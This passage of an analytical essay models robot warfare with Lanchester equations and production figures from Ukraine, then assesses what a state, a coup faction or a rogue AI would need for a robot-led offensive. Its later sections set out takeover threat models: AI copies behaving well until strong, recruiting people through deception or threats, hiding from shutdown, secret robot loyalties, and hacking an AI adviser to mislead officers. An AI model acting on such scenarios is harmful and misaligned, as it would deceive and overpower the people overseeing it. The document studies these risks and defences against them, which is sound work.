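Government contracts provide a rough check on the price per robot. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*. He said 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnias, about $250 million, were already in place. The average price would be about $10,000 if those contracts covered all 25,000 robots, and higher if they covered fewer.

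Robots' working life varies even more than their price. FPV drones and mines have cut it to three or four missions near Kupiansk, and The Insider reports an average of two for supply robots near Pokrovsk. The brigade Korshak visited lost a robot less than once a week, but it was well supported and careful about where it sent its robots, and he visited before the worst of the losses near Kupiansk.

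A $10,000 robot that lasts two missions costs $5,000 per mission, or $25 per kilogram for a 200-kilogram load. If it lasts 15 missions, the cost falls to about $3 per kilogram. Adding armour or choosing a safer route can therefore save more money than making the robot cheaper to build.

### Adding production to the attrition model

Lanchester's equations gave each side a fixed force at the start. Suppose instead that factories deliver p new robots to the front every day. Under the square law, the equations become

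$$\frac{dR}{dt} = p - hH, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = -rR$$

The robot force shrinks only while losses, hH, exceed output, p.

If each soldier in an army of 500,000 destroyed one robot every 100 days, a rate assumed here for illustration, the army would destroy 5,000 robots a day, or about 1.8 million a year. At $10,000 each, replacing them would cost $18 billion a year, which a large state could afford but a small one could not.

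Ukraine's plan for 25,000 ground robots in half a year comes to about 137 a day, less than 3 percent of those losses. That figure is for robots contracted rather than delivered. President Zelenskyy later said that the 25,000 were under contract, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine has already contracted for 25,000 ground drones*, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) gives a lower number and reports only that "thousands" had reached units. Even 9,000 deliveries in the first half of the year would be about 50 a day.

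Aerial drones are produced in far larger numbers. GEOpolitics' *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (2026) reports that Ukraine's output of FPV drones has risen from several thousand in 2022 to a projected five million in 2026, or about 13,700 a day. That would easily cover 5,000 losses, but the army also has to replace the drones it uses up in attacks. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a quarter of new drones are too faulty to fly, as in Jajcay's team, that removes another 3,400 a day and leaves only about 1,300 to build up a reserve.

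The equations also show how much production is worth in battle. With p included, the quantity that stays constant is

$$rR^2 - h\left(H - \frac{p}{h}\right)^2$$

Building a steady p robots a day therefore helps the robot force as much as removing p/h soldiers from the opposing army before the fight. The table applies this to 100,000 robots against 500,000 soldiers, with the same assumed loss rate and no new recruits.

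| New robots per day | Equivalent to removing | Effectiveness ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 soldiers | 25 |
| 137 | 13,700 soldiers | 23.6 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 soldiers | 16 |
| 2,500 | 250,000 soldiers | 6.25 |
| 4,000 | 400,000 soldiers | 1 |
| 5,000 or more | the whole army | any ratio above 0 |

In this model, even poor robots eventually win if enough of them are produced. Recruitment helps the army in the same way. If each robot puts 0.05 soldiers out of action a day, 25,000 robots inflict 1,250 losses a day, which an army can replace by recruiting at roughly Russia's pace in 2026.

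The square law exaggerates losses when few robots are in the field, because soldiers can't destroy robots they never meet. A simpler model assumes that each robot lasts L days on average, however many there are. If p new robots arrive each day, the force settles at p × L robots. With 137 new robots a day and an average life of 30 days, that is about 4,100 robots. Keeping 100,000 in the field would take about 3,300 new robots a day, or 1.2 million a year. Doubling the average life would halve the number of new robots needed.

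Actual losses in Ukraine can be estimated from the number of missions. At TechRadar's loss rate of 10 to 15 percent per mission, Ukraine would have lost 100 to 150 robots a day in October 2026, before repairs. At the Kupiansk rate, it would have lost 250 to 340 a day, far more than the contracts would replace. The true figure is probably well below the Kupiansk estimate, because Kupiansk is one of the more dangerous areas and units repair some of the damaged robots. Donors also pay for about half the robots in Korshak's brigade, so the total supply is larger than the government contracts provide.

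Published photos and videos show much lower losses, but most lost robots probably never appear in them. The Insider reports that analysts who count wrecks in these images had found 207 lost Ukrainian ground robots and 71 Russian ones by April 1, 2026. Ukraine's robots carried out 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026 alone, so if even 10 percent of those missions had ended with the loss of a robot, Ukraine would have lost 2,200.

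A group that seized a stock of robots could not produce more. If it had 2,000 armed robots and each lasted four missions, it could carry out 8,000 missions. That might be enough for a coup that lasts a few days, but not for a war of several months.

### Replacing a robot or a soldier

Bidochko argues in the online magazine War on the Rocks that Ukraine's ground robots mainly take over labour rather than make the army more lethal. Robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need about 15,000 trips to move 300 tons. The brigade also says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations.

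Bidochko's main example is a wounded soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days in autumn 2025. Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach him, and a seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey. She writes that the losses look disastrous by the usual measures of attrition, but were justifiable compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground. At $10,000 to $25,000 each, the six lost robots would have cost $60,000 to $150,000.

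The Insider compares the price of robots with the compensation the state pays when a soldier dies. A Ukrainian soldier's family receives 15 million hryvnias, about $340,000, which would buy and deploy around 35 robots. This sum doesn't include the cost of finding and training another soldier. The comparison also doesn't account for how many robots it takes to do a soldier's work. If a soldier holds a cellar for weeks and each robot lasts a day, 35 robots may not replace him for long.

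A robot is quicker to replace than a trained soldier if the parts are available. Basic training for a Ukrainian recruit takes about seven weeks, and soldiers told Steckler that FPV pilots need roughly three months to become minimally effective. US Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year. Factories can also build more robots by adding a night shift, while a rise in the birth rate would take 20 years to produce more 20-year-old recruits.

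Remote-controlled robots still need trained pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. But pilots usually survive the loss of their machines, so the army keeps the experience it would lose if an infantry soldier were killed. Good autonomous software would extend this advantage, since the force would lose no skill when a robot was destroyed.

Cheap robots help only if commanders are willing to lose them. The death payment for a Russian soldier would buy 15 to 17 unarmed Kuryers, Russia's most common tracked robot. Yet Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, says commanders are afraid of losing expensive robots, and The Insider concludes that they can find it easier to risk a soldier. In *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, Farr (2026) draws on Bidochko's analysis to argue that armies should buy common standards, communication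 links and repair capacity before armed robots, and judge success by how many hours of danger their soldiers avoid.

### Output and Chinese components

Ukraine's ground-robot programme is still growing. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) reports that the ministry has begun signing contracts for 2027 so that manufacturers can plan ahead. Fedorov wanted robots to do all frontline logistics. Most of the robots under contract are supply vehicles, followed by engineering and then combat models, so only a small share of the 137 a day would carry weapons.

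Steckler says Russia, like Ukraine, produces millions of uncrewed systems a year, most of them FPV drones. Its ground-robot programme looks smaller. Russian propagandists claim that the army has received thousands of Kuryer robots, and researchers have identified 32 Russian models, at least 20 of which have been in combat. But Chadayev admitted that Russia's use of ground robots was declining while Ukraine's was growing. Many Russian units had controlled their robots through unregistered Starlink terminals, which stopped working in February 2026.

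China's military output is harder to establish, but its industrial lead is clear. Chinese drones make up over 80 percent of the world's commercial drone market and 90 percent of the American one. Ukraine and Russia both rely heavily on Chinese parts, and sanctions have hardly stopped Russian robot makers from buying them. In principle, Beijing could slow production for both armies by restricting exports. The main exception to China's lead is advanced chips for onboard AI, a market the United States and its allies dominate. Russia obtains Nvidia chips through grey-market suppliers.

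The United States produces far fewer cheap drones. Its Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The army aims to produce and buy millions of drones within two to three years through a newer programme, SkyFoundry.

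Parts and wages explain much of the difference. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of the pay for comparable work in the United States. A drone maker said that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive", because US rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. That would make a $500 FPV drone cost $50,000, so the claim is probably an exaggeration or a comparison of different machines. Despite these rules, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

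### What slows the US military

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, examines why the American military adopts AI slowly, using autonomous drones as a case study. He identifies eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. An army with plenty of money and good software can therefore still take years to field a robot force.

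In an example from Steckler's own branch, the US Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014, although the Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The army still kept the programme until 2025, partly because officers earned promotion by reporting success. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021, in part for its commitment to the pairing.

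Testing is slow, but skipping it can be risky. The navy's Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter first flew a year after the contract, but it needed six more years of development and testing before it was cleared for operations. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve uncrewed systems and now takes as little as two weeks. It can do this because the machines are cheap. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach would be much riskier with an autonomous weapon that might attack its own side.

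New equipment also needs people who trust it and supplies that can reach it. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, an American warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones are scarce and break after about 20 launches. In the RAND paper *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Pentagon needs to change its doctrine, organisation, training and culture as well as its equipment.

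Some American programmes have moved quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later, though it is unclear how many the company can build.

Steckler expects that a total war against an opponent such as China would lower most, but not all, of the barriers. Political support and faster approvals could come quickly, but new factories and substitutes for Chinese parts would take longer. A robot force that has to expand after the war begins may therefore lose its first machines long before replacements arrive.

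### How fast robots could build robots

All these estimates assume that people build the robots. If robots could build more robots, output could grow with their number, and a small force might become very large. Most speculation about this involves humanoids, because they could in principle use the same tools and workplaces as people.

In the joint interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become "self-sufficient". Self-sufficient AI systems would have enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep expanding if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems are more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives them less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

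Cotra put current humanoid production at thousands or tens of thousands, and used 10,000 a year as an example. These are rough figures from a conversation, not a count for 2026. Both speakers agreed that today's humanoids are not very useful.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. That already requires fast growth. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. Doubling output every six months would shorten this to about seven and nine years.

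Cotra and Lee disagree about whether a humanoid's body or its software is the main obstacle. Cotra thinks it is mostly the software. If she is right, better AI could make robots with roughly today's hardware useful, and the growth in production has already begun. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, energy use and durability, which would mean his 10-to-20-year period has not yet started.

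Robots can expand their own workforce only if the average robot does enough work to build more than one replacement before it wears out. Suppose making a robot, including its parts and materials, takes 500 hours of robot labour. If robots work continuously but break down permanently after a week, each contributes 168 hours, about a third of a replacement, and the workforce shrinks. A robot that works for 5,000 hours does enough to build ten. As an example of poor durability, Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow fails.

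Lee also cites the small delivery robots made by Starship, which worked well on a university campus six years before the interview. The company has grown since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance and low profits held them back. The interviewer, Clara Collier, suggested that the incentive is much stronger in chip production, and Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than the factories can supply. Cotra expects developers to train AI on the skills of chip workers, and expects more capable systems to learn unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee doubts that textbooks contain enough of what those workers know.

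Starship's experience is good evidence that a working prototype does not guarantee rapid growth, but a government at war would care less about profit than a delivery company does. Ukraine went from several thousand FPV drones to a projected five million in four years. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, although people did the work and imported many of the parts. Humanoids are far more complicated than FPV drones, so their output would probably grow more slowly, at least until robots could do much of the work.

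A state can build a large robot force without humanoids, since it has human workers and can use simpler machines. An AI system acting for itself would need either robots that could replace those workers or people willing to work for it. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, AI could run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces. He estimates this would take tens of millions of people, because mines, cables and machines around the world need someone on site. Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers.

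## What an AI-led offensive would require

A state, a faction and an AI system acting for itself would need very different robot forces, mainly because they would start with different numbers of people working for them. A state already has soldiers, mechanics and factory workers. A faction may have a few hundred supporters, and an AI system may have only helpers who don't know they are working for it.

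### A state at war

A state at war has to beat the enemy's field army, usually over months or years. But it can give people any job its robots do badly, so the robots don't have to be as good as soldiers. Suppose two armies of 200,000 are evenly matched under the square law, and one adds 50,000 robots that are as hard to destroy as a soldier but half as deadly. By MacKay's rule for mixed forces, that army becomes about 41 percent stronger, which is enough to win.

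An army needs far more robots to replace its soldiers than to reinforce them. If the same army sent all its soldiers home, it would need about 283,000 of these robots to break even. Korshak's visit suggested that each robot takes 2 to 10 people to run, so the force would need between 570,000 and 2.8 million people, more than the number of soldiers sent home. Software that steered the robots would reduce this number, but the force would still need mechanics, drivers and guards.

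Operation Vivaldi worked by adding robots to a good army, and people chose every objective. A state can therefore win battles with robots without launching an AI-led offensive. It can also get outside help, as Ukraine does from donors and Chinese parts makers, though a supplier can withdraw it.

Occupying the enemy's country is a much larger task. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which is 800,000 to a million for a country of 40 million. This is a rule of thumb, and drones that watch the streets might lower the number. But an occupier also has to question witnesses, run courts and find local officials who will work for it, and armed robots do none of this. A state that only wants the other army to stop fighting, or to leave a province, avoids most of the problem.

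### A nuclear-armed opponent

A country with nuclear weapons can refuse to surrender even after losing its army, because it can still threaten to destroy the attacker's cities. Nuclear powers have accepted defeat in distant wars, including Vietnam and Afghanistan, but none has yet had to decide whether to accept the conquest of its own territory. An attacker with better robots might therefore take a border province from such a country, but advancing on its capital would risk nuclear war.

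AI could weaken this protection if it helped the attacker find and destroy the weapons first, but the attacker would need near-perfect results. If a country has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 87 percent. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, so a single fault in the command network could change the result by affecting many attempts at once. Submarines at sea are also hard to find, however good the attacker's software is.

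An attempt to disarm a nuclear power could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, because a government that expects to lose its weapons within hours has a reason to use them while it can. For a state with a strong robot force, the hardest part of such a war may be winning without frightening the enemy into a nuclear launch.

### A small group seizing power

A group attempting a coup has to take control of the government before the rest of the state can organise against it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But plotters have always needed soldiers who would follow them.

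Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order or warn others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. If robots replaced the soldiers and obeyed only one person, that person could attempt a coup alone.

If a coup needs ten officers and each independently has a 70 percent chance of going along, the chance that all ten do so is about 3 percent. Real officers would watch what the others did, so their choices would not be independent. Still, a leader who commands the robots directly doesn't have to persuade any of the ten.

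Forethought describes four ways in which someone could gain such a force:

- The military designs its robots to put one leader's orders above the law.
- A developer secretly makes the robots loyal to itself, and the military's tests don't reveal this.
- Hackers take over robots that the military has already deployed.
- A company or an official uses AI to design and build a private force before anyone notices.

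The first three routes require a military that has already deployed fully autonomous robots on a large scale. All four require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. According to Forethought, such AI did not exist in 2025 but is plausible within five to ten years. Today's ground robots each require 2 to 10 people, so a coup with 2,000 of them would involve 4,000 to 20,000 people. Using them would therefore do little to reduce the number of people plotters need.

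### Why a coup doesn't require beating the whole army

Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those units could stop the rest of the army from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. The plotters need to be stronger only at a few places in the capital, and only until other commanders conclude that the new government has won.

Suppose a faction with 2,000 armed robots sends 400 to each of five sites, each guarded by 100 soldiers. A robot then needs to be only one sixteenth as effective as a soldier under the square law, or one quarter as effective under the linear law. If the same 2,000 robots faced an army of 200,000 that fought as one force, each robot would need to be 10,000 times as effective as a soldier under the square law, or 100 times as effective under the linear law.

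Spreading out is dangerous if the army reacts. If 5,000 loyal soldiers attacked one of the sites, the 400 robots there would need a ratio of 156 under the square law or 12.5 under the linear law. Gathering all 2,000 robots would reduce this to 6.25 or 2.5, but the faction would have to abandon the other four sites. After the first day, robots that charge overnight would be out of action for about half the time, and having half as many on duty would quadruple the ratio required under the square law.

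AI could help the plotters delay that reaction. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on a single AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell every officer that the coup has broad support. Soldiers who believe this stay in barracks. Such a deception might help a faction more than better weapons would, though any officer could check the claim by telephone.

### Where a robot coup could fail

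In many coups, loyal units hold back partly because they don't want to shoot at people they have trained with. They wouldn't have that reason to spare robots, so they might be more willing to fight. But robots don't change sides when crowds appeal to them, as some soldiers did in Moscow in August 1991. No one has attempted a coup with robots, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Good weapons and surprise have not been enough in past attempts to seize power. In July 2016, Turkish coup plotters had fighter jets, helicopters and tanks, but the general staff later said that only 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces, had taken part. The president reached the public through a video call shown on television, crowds went into the streets, most of the army stayed loyal, and the coup had failed by the next morning.

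An attacker can fail even if the army does not resist. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, several thousand troops took Berlin while the regular army declined to defend the government. Workers then called a general strike, many civil servants ignored the plotters' orders, and the new regime lasted only about four days.

Forethought replies that AI workers could replace strikers and make civil disobedience ineffective, but that would be true only if AI had already taken over essential jobs. Software could perhaps replace many officials within days, but someone would still have to run the power stations, drive supplies and repair the robots. If the military automates before the electricity industry does, a strike at power stations could leave the robots unable to recharge.

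Forethought recommends that armies buy robots from several suppliers, divide control of them among many officers and give people a hard-wired way to switch them off. If one of four equal suppliers had built a secret loyalty into its robots, they would face three times as many loyal ones and would need to be more than nine times as effective to win under the square law. Using several suppliers would not give this protection if all four had designed their machines with the same compromised AI. A leader determined to seize power might also remove the safeguards first.

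### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

An AI system fighting for itself has no country behind it and may have to face several armies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could still win without being smarter than people. He assumes that they work together to overpower humanity and leaves aside why they would want to.

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that the first system able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for

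$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The developer could run about 300 million copies of the system for a year, over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. The figures come from Ajeya Cotra's research on computing needs and assume the system arrives around 2036. They are uncertain, and if running the system took 100 times as much computing, the number of copies would fall to about three million.

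Karnofsky then describes how the copies might use their numbers to gain power. They behave well for years while companies and armies put more of them to work. Some recruit people through pay, promises, threats or deception to rent buildings and servers where the copies are safe from shutdown. The copies there design weapons and manufacture robots, and they attack only when they expect to win.

In Lanchester's equations, R is the number of robots in the fight, so 300 million copies of an AI with 20,000 robots still have an R of 20,000. But the copies would remove the shortage of pilots. An army with 100,000 drones and 5,000 crews could fly all its drones at once instead of one in twenty. Under Lanchester's square law, flying 20 times as many drones would make the force 400 times as strong, provided its communication links keep working.

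The argument also depends heavily on AI systems cooperating. Critics say that many companies and governments will have AI, so the systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the systems share an interest in defeating people. That follows from his starting assumption, but he doesn't argue in this essay that the assumption is likely. If half the world's AI systems kept working for people, the attackers would face an opponent with equally good pilots and planners.

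Limiting the number of AI systems might not remove the danger either. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares unused computing power to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI system that escaped control could copy itself onto poorly protected servers, and if there were few other AI systems, it would have little competition for them.

### The need for robotic industry

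The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* focuses on the physical requirements, which Karnofsky treats briefly. It argues that an AI system could rule without robots by acting through people, but that it would need those people until robots ran its power supply, factories and chip plants. The essay assumes that neither vastly superhuman AI nor microscopic self-copying machines are possible.

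In one scenario, an AI system first takes control of one country through human figureheads. It then builds a robot economy there, and attacks other countries only when that economy is large enough. Building the economy is the most dangerous stage for the AI, because other states can see the factories and bomb them before they are finished. The robot economy would eventually have to approach the size of the world economy.

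The forum essay suggests that this stage might take around a year, which looks far too short. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million in a year would mean doubling their number about every four weeks. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years after a working prototype seems more realistic for humanoids. Simpler robots would take less time, but they would leave more work for people.

A war of this kind would use up robots quickly. If each robot lasted 30 days, a force of one million would need about 33,000 replacements a day, or 12 million a year. At $10,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion a year, which a rich country could pay. Keeping mines, factories and transport working while other countries attack them would be harder.

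### Power, chips and repairs

Human workers could stop an AI system's war by leaving their jobs. In his joint interview with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. An AI system without those workers could face the same problem.

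An AI system could avoid the problem by keeping the workers. Most people in a power station or a chip plant would not know that their customer, or their customer's owner, was an AI system. Karnofsky expects human allies to sign contracts and hold property on its behalf. Relying on the workers makes open war less attractive, since they might stop once they learned who they were supplying, and bombing or a blockade would interrupt their work.

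An AI system that already controlled large data centres could fight for months without making new chips, but it would need electricity from the start. A short war with captured machines is therefore easier to imagine than a long one with newly built robots. Cotra also mentions a path without humanoids, in which superhuman AI develops biologically inspired machines that can copy themselves. That would make most of these objections irrelevant, but it relies on technology that nobody has built.

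### Detection and attacks on data centres

Governments might notice an AI system's preparations and stop them early. Karnofsky accepts there would probably be warning signs, but doubts they would be enough. He points to civil wars, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. Any server farms or drone factories would officially belong to people, and their purpose might be unclear.

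Servers are easier to hide than a robot army, because a rented data centre looks much like any other, while a million robots need factories, test grounds and thousands of lorries. An AI system could disguise a build-up as a government's ordinary rearmament, but it would then need that government's protection. That protection might include a nuclear deterrent, which would make other states hesitate to bomb the AI system's data centres.

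If governments did attack, the AI system could survive by keeping copies in many places. If it ran at 20 sites and the attackers had an independent 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance that at least one site survived would be about 88 percent. But if the attacks also destroyed its factories and charging stations, the AI system would have to rebuild its army while facing enemies who now knew about it.

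### Using people as fighters

An AI system might avoid open battle. It could encourage two countries to fight each other, support one side in a civil war, or offer a government weapons in exchange for territory and protection. Human soldiers on its side could search cellars, guard prisoners and repair vehicles, jobs that robots still do badly. Cortés also relied on local fighters, who made up most of his army.

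Recruiting people to fight is the most convincing reply to the objection that robots can't hold ground, but it largely gives up the idea of a robot army. People who fight for pay may leave when the pay stops or when they start losing, and those the AI has deceived may learn the truth. The AI would have to keep their loyalty for years while rival governments offered them money and safety to desert.

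Civilians could resist too. Lee hopes that people would not tolerate an AI that directed them through earpieces. They could refuse to work, hide fugitives or damage cables and transformers. An AI system could respond with surveillance, rewards or violence. If it still needed tens of millions of workers, as Lee estimates, large-scale violence would damage its economy. Its position would become much stronger once robots could replace those workers.

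### Seizing or disabling military machines

Hacking would let a faction or an AI system gain robots without building them, and tests of existing weapons suggest that this is a real danger. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. In some tests they took control of systems with fairly simple tools. The Pentagon has had years to fix those faults, but the weapons it now buys contain more software.

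AI systems can already do much of the work of hacking. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude system to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. AI systems have become considerably better at hacking since then. However, the targets in that operation were ordinary organisations, and an intruder in an office network cannot necessarily reach a combat robot or fire its weapon.

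Disabling a robot is easier than taking it over. An attacker can stop it by breaking any one of several things it needs, such as its navigation, communications or charging station. The Starlink cut-off, for example, stopped many Russian ground robots without anyone hacking the robots themselves. To use a robot, an attacker has to control all of the things it needs and keep the owner from taking them back.

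Weapons with more autonomy may be harder to seize in flight. The drones launched at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so a hacker could not have sent them new orders by radio. An attacker could still have changed their software in the factory or while their crews prepared them. Forethought warns that if many robots share the same software, a few weaknesses could be enough to compromise most of an army's autonomous machines.

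### RAND's work on stopping a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials, discussed a fictional attack by AI agents. In the first part, hacked vehicles, drones, robots and other systems cause disruption across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and have begun to take over factories.

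The participants' response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help to contain it, and they could hardly do both. An AI system that hid its role could therefore delay the response or set its opponents against each other.

Participants also judged the US government poorly able to shut down such machines. Private companies own most of them, so the government would need the companies' cooperation. Some suggested building physical off-switches into them, since hackers might disable software-based ones. These were opinions about an invented crisis, so the exercises are better evidence of American preparations than of what AI can do.

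Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic measures against an AI system that had spread around the world:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 of them. Many computers might survive inside buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.
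- Shutting down the internet would require control over organisations in many countries, and a capable AI system might find other routes. The shutdown would also disrupt the communications that people needed to fight back.
- Specialised software could compete with the rogue AI for computers or remove it from them. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the software might itself get out of control.

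Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that preventing such a crisis matters most. He did not assess local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, in detail, but thinks they would probably work better when the target is known. An AI system that fought with a large robot army would present many known targets. His pessimistic findings apply more to finding a hidden AI system than to defeating its forces in the field.

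Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes another RAND paper that is more hopeful about protecting critical infrastructure, even from a superintelligent attacker. Vermeer argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human would be harder for an AI than many people believe.

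### Requirements in the three cases

The table uses one example for each case. The state sends 100,000 robots against 100,000 soldiers, the faction has the 2,000 robots described above, and the AI system has a million. The world's armed forces have roughly 20 million active members, but an AI system that could fight one country at a time might face only 500,000 of them. The effectiveness ratios are given as ranges, with one of Lanchester's laws giving each end. C marks a calculation from stated assumptions, and J marks a judgement.

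| Task | State at war | Small group seizing power | AI system fighting for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the opponent in time | A field army, over months or years (J) | Guards and the first units to respond, within hours or days (J) | One state or an alliance, probably over years (J) |
| Effectiveness ratio to exceed | 1, or 0.3 to 0.51 if the soldiers quit after losing 30% (C) | 0.06 to 0.25 against 100 guards per site; 2.5 to 6.25 if all the robots meet 5,000 soldiers (C) | 0.25 to 0.5 against 500,000 soldiers; 20 to 400 against 20 million (C) |
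| Keep control | Remote control is enough while links hold (J) | Robots obey the group and ignore their lawful commanders (J) | Most robots can continue the attack without a link (J) |
| Take and hold ground | Robots go first, and infantry clear and hold (J) | A few sites at first, then the whole administration (J) | Robots clear towns themselves, or people fight for the AI (J) |
| Replace losses | About 3,300 robots a day if each lasts 30 days (C) | Hardly possible, so the group must win within days (J) | About 33,000 robots a day if each lasts 30 days (C) |
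| People needed to run the robots | 200,000 to a million at today's rate (C) | 4,000 to 20,000 at today's rate (C); very few with full autonomy (J) | Tens of millions of workers across the economy, until robots can replace them (J) |
| Hardest task | Defeating a nuclear power without causing a nuclear war (J) | Getting people to obey after the first few days (J) | Building and protecting an industry, or keeping human allies (J) |
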